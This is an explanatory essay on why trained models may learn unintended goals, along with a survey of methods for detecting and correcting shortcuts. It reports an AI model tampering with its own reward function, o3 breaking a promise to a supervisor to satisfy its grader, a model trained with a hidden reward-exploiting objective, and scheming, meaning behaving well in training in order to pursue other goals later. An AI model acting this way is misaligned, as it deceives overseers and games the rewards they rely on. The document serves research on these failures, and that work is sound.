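In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Zack Davis agrees that training does not put a representation of the loss inside the model, but asks why anyone would expect or want it to. When a statistician fits a line to points by minimizing the squared error, the result is a line that has no tendency to minimize squared errors elsewhere.

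What a model learns also depends on the data. Suppose the model is a single number fitted to the values 0, 0 and 9. Minimizing squared error gives the average, 3, and minimizing absolute error gives the middle value, 0. If the data were 0, 0 and 0, both would give 0. The loss determines how the model responds to the data, so we can't tell how "a model trained to minimize squared error" will behave without knowing the data. Davis therefore thinks the useful question is how the model's outputs extend its training examples, not whether an agent inside it has adopted the loss as its goal. He can't rule out that an agent could emerge inside a trained network, but he thinks it more likely that someone will deliberately build an agent with networks as parts, which would call for different precautions.

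This is a good objection to treating the loss as a purpose that training fails to give the model, but most of the practical problem remains. Like the strings of brackets, the training levels in CoinRun fit two rules, "go to the coin" and "go to the end", so we can't tell from them which one an agent will learn. Yudkowsky was criticizing proposals that rely on a model adopting its loss as a goal, and Davis also thinks models won't do this. They disagree instead about whether trained networks are likely to contain agents with goals of their own.

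### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner similarly argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the update rule in reinforcement learning only strengthens the computations that led to the reward. Training therefore does not necessarily produce what he calls a *reward optimizer*, an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward, though textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as if it did.

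Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing trash and bins, so the updates strengthen its responses to them. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no reason to press it, because training never strengthened any tendency to act to get the button pressed. Pressing it might even change the robot so that it stopped putting trash away.

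Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily select agents that want reward, because training selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches the one red object in a room, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as getting rewards. He also uses the example of evolution, agreeing with Yudkowsky that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it.

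Turner's argument has limits, most of which he states. It concerns methods such as REINFORCE that adjust a policy directly, and it depends on what the network computes before training begins. A robot that starts from random parameters has no concept of reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and AI systems that seek them. In a later defence of the essay, Turner says that he had not appreciated this in 2022 and now considers reward optimization more likely.

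He still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. He distinguishes it from *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. Models often game specifications, but a Claude model tampered with its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials in an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged it to do so.

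### Language models that follow the grader

For a language model, the reward often comes from a *grader*, an automatic process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models follow what they believe the grader rewards. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does this behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

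Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then worked on a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might treat such a statement as false or detect that it was being tested.

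The models were copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning for capabilities only, with no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model followed the grader. A model that had only learned to complete tasks would have broken the promise equally often in both cases, and one that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In 14 coding evaluations involving harmless style preferences, the models also sided with the grader more often on average as training progressed, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to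 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

The test has some weaknesses. Both sets of documents made the early model break its promise much less often than before, so the documents themselves affected honesty. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The saved copies of o3 also had not gone through safety training, which might have changed their behaviour.

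The results weaken Turner's original reason for expecting agents to ignore their reward, but they do not show a model that meets his definition of a reward optimizer. The model from late in training completed its task and did not tamper with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for another purpose.

Anticipating the grader may be a harder proxy to remove than the one in CoinRun, where the agent learned to run to the end of the level. Moving the coin exposes that agent, but adding new, correctly graded tasks doesn't expose a model that anticipates the grader, because it will do well on those too.

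### Counting goals

Some writers argue that training is unlikely to produce the intended goal because so many other goals are possible. In the version presented in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), few of the vast number of goals an AI system could have are compatible with human survival, so we should expect it to have one of the others unless we have a good reason to expect one of those few. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar idea in another page of their supplement, on why an AI might pursue something different from its training target. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Joe Carlsmith has applied a version of the argument to *scheming*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas honest good behaviour requires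 a fairly specific one.

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They describe a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, but the network generalized. Networks that fail this way exist, often close to the ones that training finds. Researchers produced some by rewarding errors on new data, and these networks fitted their training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on other examples. Ordinary training didn't produce such networks and reached 98.5% accuracy. Belrose and Pope conclude that you can't predict which function training will select by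 counting the possibilities, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Steven Byrnes argues that a proper count, which counts programs instead of functions, already favours simple functions. Suppose every program is a string of 20 bits. A rule that needs only the first ten bits leaves the other ten free, so 1,024 programs implement it, while only 32 implement a rule that needs 15 bits. Someone who counts this way will therefore expect simple rules and good generalization, and can still say that programs with unintended goals outnumber the others.

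Byrnes adds that examples may not narrow down the goals of a very capable system. An agent that wants something absurd and understands its situation would give the right answers in training to get what it wants later, so every goal would fit the data. But he accepts that this kind of scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and doubts that it describes current language models well. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, which makes it less likely if training favours fast solutions.

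Another commenter answered that when some possibilities are more likely than others, the conclusion depends entirely on their probabilities. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. In CoinRun, countless strange rules would have worked on the 2% of levels with a misplaced coin and failed on others, but the agents mostly learned to go to the coin.

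### What each side has to show

The argument therefore depends on the inductive bias of training. Let W₁ be the total probability that this bias gives to versions of the intended goal, before seeing any data, and W₂ the total for all unintended goals that fit the training. Then

P(unintended goal | fits the training) = W₂ / (W₁ + W₂)

Suppose W₁ is 0.01 and a million unintended goals fit. If each has a probability of one in a billion, W₂ is 0.001 and the chance of an unintended goal is about 9%. If each of the same million goals instead has a probability of one in ten million, W₂ is 0.1 and the chance is about 91%.

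Those who expect unintended goals have to show that W₂ is large under the training methods developers actually use, and that the likely alternatives would lead to serious harm. The squirrel argument is more useful for this than a count, because it gives a reason to expect certain proxies, namely that they are easier to reach. Højmark and colleagues give a similar reason when they suggest that anticipating the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. When a model was trained on bad medical advice, the general solution likewise fitted the examples more efficiently than the narrow one.

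Anyone who expects training to produce the intended goal has to show that W₁ dominates even when an easier proxy fits. The addition example doesn't show this, because its test problems came from the same source as the training problems and no simple rival rule fitted them all. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that accuracy often carries over to fairly different test sets, but the 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored almost equally on standard images and very differently on pixelated ones. Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. That is the right kind of argument, but it applies less clearly to a model that follows its grader, which doesn't need to make such a sharp change.

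Researchers have begun to replace such arguments with predictions for maze agents. Brown and Young model an agent's preferences with a few hidden variables and simulate how training would change them to predict the agent's choices between objects. The predictions were accurate, even for types of training that the method had not been fitted to. The method relies on the designers already knowing which features an agent could come to value, and nobody knows this for a language model.

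## How can the gap be found and narrowed?

Even when designers can't predict which rule a model will learn, they can examine the model after training. If it follows an unintended rule, they can retrain it with different data, a different loss or an extra constraint. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from image classifiers, because researchers can build images to which different rules give different labels.

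### Tests where the rules disagree

A test can tell two rules apart only if they give different answers to it. Suppose the designers of the cow classifier suspect that it follows one of three rules:

| Photograph | Cattle-shaped animal | Grass | Cattle-shaped animal on grass, straw or asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty meadow | No | Yes | No |
| Cow on sand | Yes | No | No |

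A photograph of an empty meadow tests whether the model labels grass alone as a cow, but testing whether it also needs a familiar surface to recognize a cow requires a photograph of a cow on sand. More photographs of cows on grass would not help identify which rule the model learned.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a widely used dataset for such tests, called *Waterbirds*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has its usual background:

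| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background. Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy in each of the four groups and an average weighted by the group sizes in training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so errors on them barely lower the weighted average.

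These tests cover only the differences someone thought to check. For example, swapping backgrounds would not reveal that a network relies on traces of JPEG compression. Comparing copies trained from different random seeds can reveal a problem nobody anticipated, but it misses errors that all the copies share.

### Changing one feature at a time

If a classifier does badly on photographs of cows on sand, the cause may be something other than the sand, such as the brighter light at a beach. Changing only the background of an image removes most of this doubt. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

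| Training birds with their usual background | Original test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The background therefore caused most of the errors. Even the network that had never seen a bird on an unusual background recognized the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a positive score means "waterbird", a gull might contribute 2 and a forest −3. The total is −1, so the network outputs "landbird" even though it has detected the gull.

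An edit can introduce a new cue while removing an old one. In another dataset, *Dominoes*, each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. Blacking out the top half removes the digit, but the network may treat the black area as evidence for a 1, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0.

Researchers can also make two features conflict in the same image. Kirichenko and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin by shape only 21.4% of the time.

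### Looking inside the model

An *attribution map* marks the parts of an input that most affected the output. Grad-CAM, a common method for images, uses the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer computes. Each grid records where one feature is active. Grad-CAM calculates how fast the score for a class rises with the values in each grid, weights the grids by these rates and adds them together.

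In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) applied Grad-CAM to two classifiers trained on images that join a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Both classifiers gave the same answer to a training image, but Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one and the photograph for the other, so a person could tell them apart without new labels.

A map shows where the useful information is but not what it is, so a map that highlights a cow could come from a classifier that uses the animal's shape or from one that uses the texture of its hide. Maps are also less helpful when a cue is spread over the whole image. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions each contained enough information to identify the hospital.

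Kirichenko and colleagues used a linear probe on networks trained on Dominoes images, which show a digit above another picture. The digit always predicted the label in training, and the networks relied on it entirely. When the two halves disagreed, their accuracy in the worst group was 0%. But the probe could still accurately identify the bottom picture from the final convolutional layer if it was another digit or an item of clothing. For cars and trucks, the probe worked well only when the digit predicted the wrong label in at least 1% of the training images.

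This refines the earlier finding by Harshay Shah and colleagues that networks ignore a complex feature when a simple one is enough. A network may compute the complex feature but give it almost no weight in the answer.

A probe can detect only a feature that someone has chosen and supplied examples of. As with the networks trained on orbits, detecting a feature doesn't show that the network uses it. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues also requires a guess about the rule behind the data.

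### A search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well such methods work when investigators don't know what to look for. They trained a language model to exploit the flaws of *reward models*, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning. The model learned about these flaws from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.

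Four teams who did not know the objective then searched the model for anything concerning. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

This is encouraging evidence that access to a model's parameters and training data helps. But the researchers had planted the objective by training the model on documents that described it, so searching the training data could lead almost directly to the objective. An objective that developed gradually from rewards would leave no such documents. The teams also had reason to suspect a problem with the model.

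### Minimizing the largest group loss

Once designers know which groups of inputs a model gets wrong, they can change what training minimizes. Instead of the average loss, *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) minimizes the largest of the group losses:

L_DRO(w) = max over g of L_g(w)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. The method that Sagawa and colleagues developed gives each group a weight. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η_q · loss), where η_q is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then takes an ordinary gradient step, multiplied by the group's weight.

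Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.1 and 2, and η_q is 0.5. After one example from each, the weights are about 0.28 and 0.72, so the group with the larger loss now has more influence on the parameters.

Group DRO can fail when a large network fits every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst one, so there is almost nothing left to correct, and the failure appears only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried to prevent a perfect fit on Waterbirds, either by making the penalty on parameter size 10,000 times stronger than usual or by stopping training after one epoch.

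| Training method | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Under the strong penalty, neither method could fit every training example. Ordinary training fit the rarest cases poorly, with a training accuracy of only 35.7% on its worst group, while group DRO kept this figure at 97.5%. The penalty had opposite effects on the worst group's test accuracy, depending on which loss it was used with.

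Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.134 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. When used with the strong penalty, the best value of C raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

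A simpler alternative is to draw examples from every group equally often. With careful tuning, this reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. It worked less well on *MultiNLI*, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and a model can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. Equal sampling reached 64.8% in the worst group, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

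Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the labels need not be exact. In *CelebA*, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. The worst accuracy among the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with exact labels and 37.8% with ordinary training under the same penalty.

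### Retraining only the last layer

If a network already detects the bird but gives too much weight to the background, it may be enough to change the weights in its last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of this *deep feature reweighting*:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size.

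In the balanced data, the background does not predict the kind of bird, so giving it weight does little to reduce the training loss. In the earlier example, if the new layer reduced the forest's contribution from −3 to −0.5, the gull would score 1.5 and the network would classify it correctly.

The table compares worst-group accuracy on four datasets, with average accuracy in brackets. *CivilComments* is a collection of online comments. A model trained on it can use mentions of groups, such as religions, as a shortcut for labelling comments "toxic".

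| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

The new last layer did about as well as group DRO, although it needed group labels only for a small validation set. Both methods lowered average accuracy, which is expected because the background helps predict the label when most test images resemble the training images.

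The method also works on large networks, but less completely. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and trained the new layer on versions of the images with their textures removed. The share of answers based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised the share to 81.4%. The original features therefore contained some information about shape, but far less than a network could learn.

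Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Other follow-up research has reduced the need for group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiu and colleagues that withholds some training examples at random, then retrains the last layer with extra weight on those the network gets wrong.

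### Rules that hold in every environment

Sometimes designers don't know which feature is the shortcut, but do know that their data come from several sources, or environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which uses differences between the environments to find features whose relation to the label stays the same. It searches for features on which the same final layer is optimal in every environment.

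Suppose the grass rule is right for 80% of photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. A classifier gives a score of s for grass and −s for no grass, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability. The best s is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first country and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single value of s is best in both. If a rule based on the animal's shape is right 95% of the time in each country, its best s is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in both.

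The practical version of IRM adds a penalty to the loss:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ · (dRᵉ(v · f)/dv at v = 1)² ]

Here Rᵉ is the loss in environment e, f is the classifier's score, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and v multiplies the score. The derivative is zero if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment.

With equal numbers of photographs from the two countries, ordinary training on grass alone would give s = 1.73, or a probability of 0.85. The derivative is then 0.087 in the first country, where the classifier is too confident, and −0.087 in the second, where it isn't confident enough. These derivatives cancel out in ordinary training, but IRM adds their squares, so its penalty favours the rule based on shape.

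In practice, IRM has shown little advantage over well-tuned ordinary training. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets, each divided into several sources, or *domains*. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the remaining one and repeated this for every domain. They trained 45,900 networks in total, giving each method the same number of attempts to find good settings, such as the learning rate.

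The results depended on which data they used to choose the settings:

| Settings chosen on | Ordinary, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. On Colored MNIST, where colour is a deliberate shortcut, IRM did much better, but only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled data from the test domain. A designer preparing for an unknown domain would not have that data. Tuning on the familiar domains, where colour helps, can favour the shortcut that IRM is meant to remove.

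Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of ordinary training partly to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as cropping and altered colours. They view these changes as a way to remove features. For example, if colours vary at random, colour no longer predicts the label. They caution that their results do not refute earlier work, because competing methods might benefit from the same techniques. Every method assumes that something stays the same between domains, and the training data cannot confirm that this will hold in a new one.

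IRM also has theoretical problems. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that a classifier can almost satisfy IRM's penalty and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on inputs far from the training data. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ordinary training, with further tuning, outperformed the specialized methods then available on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) studies a newer variant of IRM and describes another that uses additional information to infer unlabelled environments.

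### Several models and a person's choice

When the shortcut holds for every training example, weighting groups or averaging over environments can't remove it. Lee and colleagues instead train several classifiers that all fit the data but rely on different features, then use a little extra information to choose one.

Their classifiers share most of a network but have separate final parts, called *heads*. Every head must fit the labelled training images. An added penalty uses unlabelled images from the place where the model will be used, and it rewards heads whose answers to these images are statistically independent. The penalty is the *mutual information* between the answers a and b of two heads:

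I = Σ P(a, b) · log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

If two heads always agree and say "cow" half the time, I is log 2, or 0.693. If they always give opposite answers, I is also 0.693, because each answer still determines the other. A head therefore can't lower I by just reversing another head's answers, which would produce constant disagreement without using a different feature. If the answers are independent, I is zero. If the unlabelled images include cows on sand and empty meadows, one head can learn to use the animal and another the landscape.

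To choose a head, a person can label the images on which the heads disagree most, or look at attribution maps of the training images. Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had its usual background. With two heads and 16 labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, versus 34.8% for two classifiers trained independently. The independent classifiers shared the same bias, so having two of them barely helped. Even with four labels, the method did better than last-layer retraining with 128 labels.

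The method also did well in a larger test on images of tumour tissue from a hospital absent from the labelled training data. Its accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. It did much worse on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A method that retrains with more weight on the examples an ordinary network gets wrong reached 81.1%, but the researchers had used group labels to choose its settings. When the settings were chosen without those labels, its worst-group accuracy fell to 40.6%.

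The unlabelled images must include cases where the features disagree. If none shows a cow on sand or a meadow without cows, training on them won't teach one head to detect the animal and another the landscape. The person must also be able to recognize which head is right. That may be impossible in the thought experiment about the diamond in the vault, where the two reporters might disagree only on thefts that people cannot detect.

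No method for image classifiers has become a general solution. In 2026, Marty and colleagues still used Waterbirds to introduce the problem of shortcuts. Corrections to newer kinds of model can have a drawback similar to the loss of average accuracy on Waterbirds. For example, Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning made a vision-language model worse at ordinary questions.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

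In language models, designers may know that fine-tuning will bring out an unwanted concept but have no examples that show the right behaviour elsewhere. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, address this by changing the model's activations instead of the data. They first find directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept, using tools such as sparse autoencoders. They then remove those directions throughout fine-tuning. If h is a list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the removal is

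h′ = h − (h · v) · v

The two-feature model shows why this can work. Its training example is (1, 3), where the second number is the incidental feature. Removing that feature during training changes the input to (1, 0). The gradient for its weight is then always zero, so gradient descent starting from zero weights ends at the intended weights, (1, 0). After training, the designers stop removing the feature. Given the full input (1, −3), the model still outputs the right answer, 1, because its weight on the second number is zero.

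Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on three fine-tuning tasks, including one that produces emergent misalignment. In that case, it reduced misaligned answers by a factor of ten without harming performance on the training task. The method requires no examples from the situations where the model might misbehave, but someone must find and recognize the concept, and the concept must correspond to directions that can be removed.

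Removing a direction can also block more learning than intended. In Nadaf's 2026 experiment, it stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour as well. This did no harm because the behaviour was bad, but if a useful skill shared a direction with an unwanted concept, removing that direction could prevent the model from learning the skill.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* changes only the instructions that accompany the training examples. If the examples contain an unwanted behaviour, the developers add an instruction that asks for it, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models, for example, on programs that pass the given tests but fail on other inputs, and changed the training prompts to ask for such programs. Across four settings, models trained this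 way learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the wanted skills.

The method works better with an instruction that already makes the original model show the behaviour. One possible explanation is that such an instruction makes the gradient smaller. Suppose a model would choose a flawed program with probability 0.02 after an ordinary request, and 0.9 after a request for a flawed program. If the choice is a single token and the loss is logarithmic, the gradient for that token's score is the probability minus 1, which is −0.98 in the first case and −0.1 in the second. Training therefore changes the model about a tenth as much at that step when the request is explicit.

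In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), they added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, and the resulting models were less misaligned in standard tests.

*Conditional misalignment* then repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and tested the model with a range of other instructions. The misalignment returned under several of them, including a harmless one. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tests on the original GPT-4.1 and on a version trained on secure code. They also gave the model the malicious instruction from training, but this is a weaker test because the instruction openly asks for bad behaviour. Misalignment after a harmless instruction is more worrying because a developer could write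 one without expecting any effect.

Inoculation can make the unwanted behaviour depend on the context instead of removing it, so that it no longer appears in the usual tests. Developers who use the method need to test the model with many different instructions. They also need to know which behaviour to name in the training prompt, and Ye and colleagues found that this can be hard to tell from the data.

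### Where the extra information comes from

All of these corrections add information to training that the original loss lacks. Group DRO uses group labels, last-layer retraining uses balanced examples, and IRM uses the source of each example. Lee and colleagues' method uses unlabelled images and a person's choice, and the methods for language models need someone to name the unwanted concept or behaviour.

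In the two-feature model, one new example is enough to determine the intended weights, (1, 0). Any weights that satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the original data. If a designer adds the input (1, −3) with the label 1, the weights must also satisfy w₁ − 3w₂ = 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both equations. But a designer who mistakes the incidental feature for the intended one will label the same input −1. Training will fit that label just as well, and the only solution will be (0, 1/3), which ignores the intended feature.
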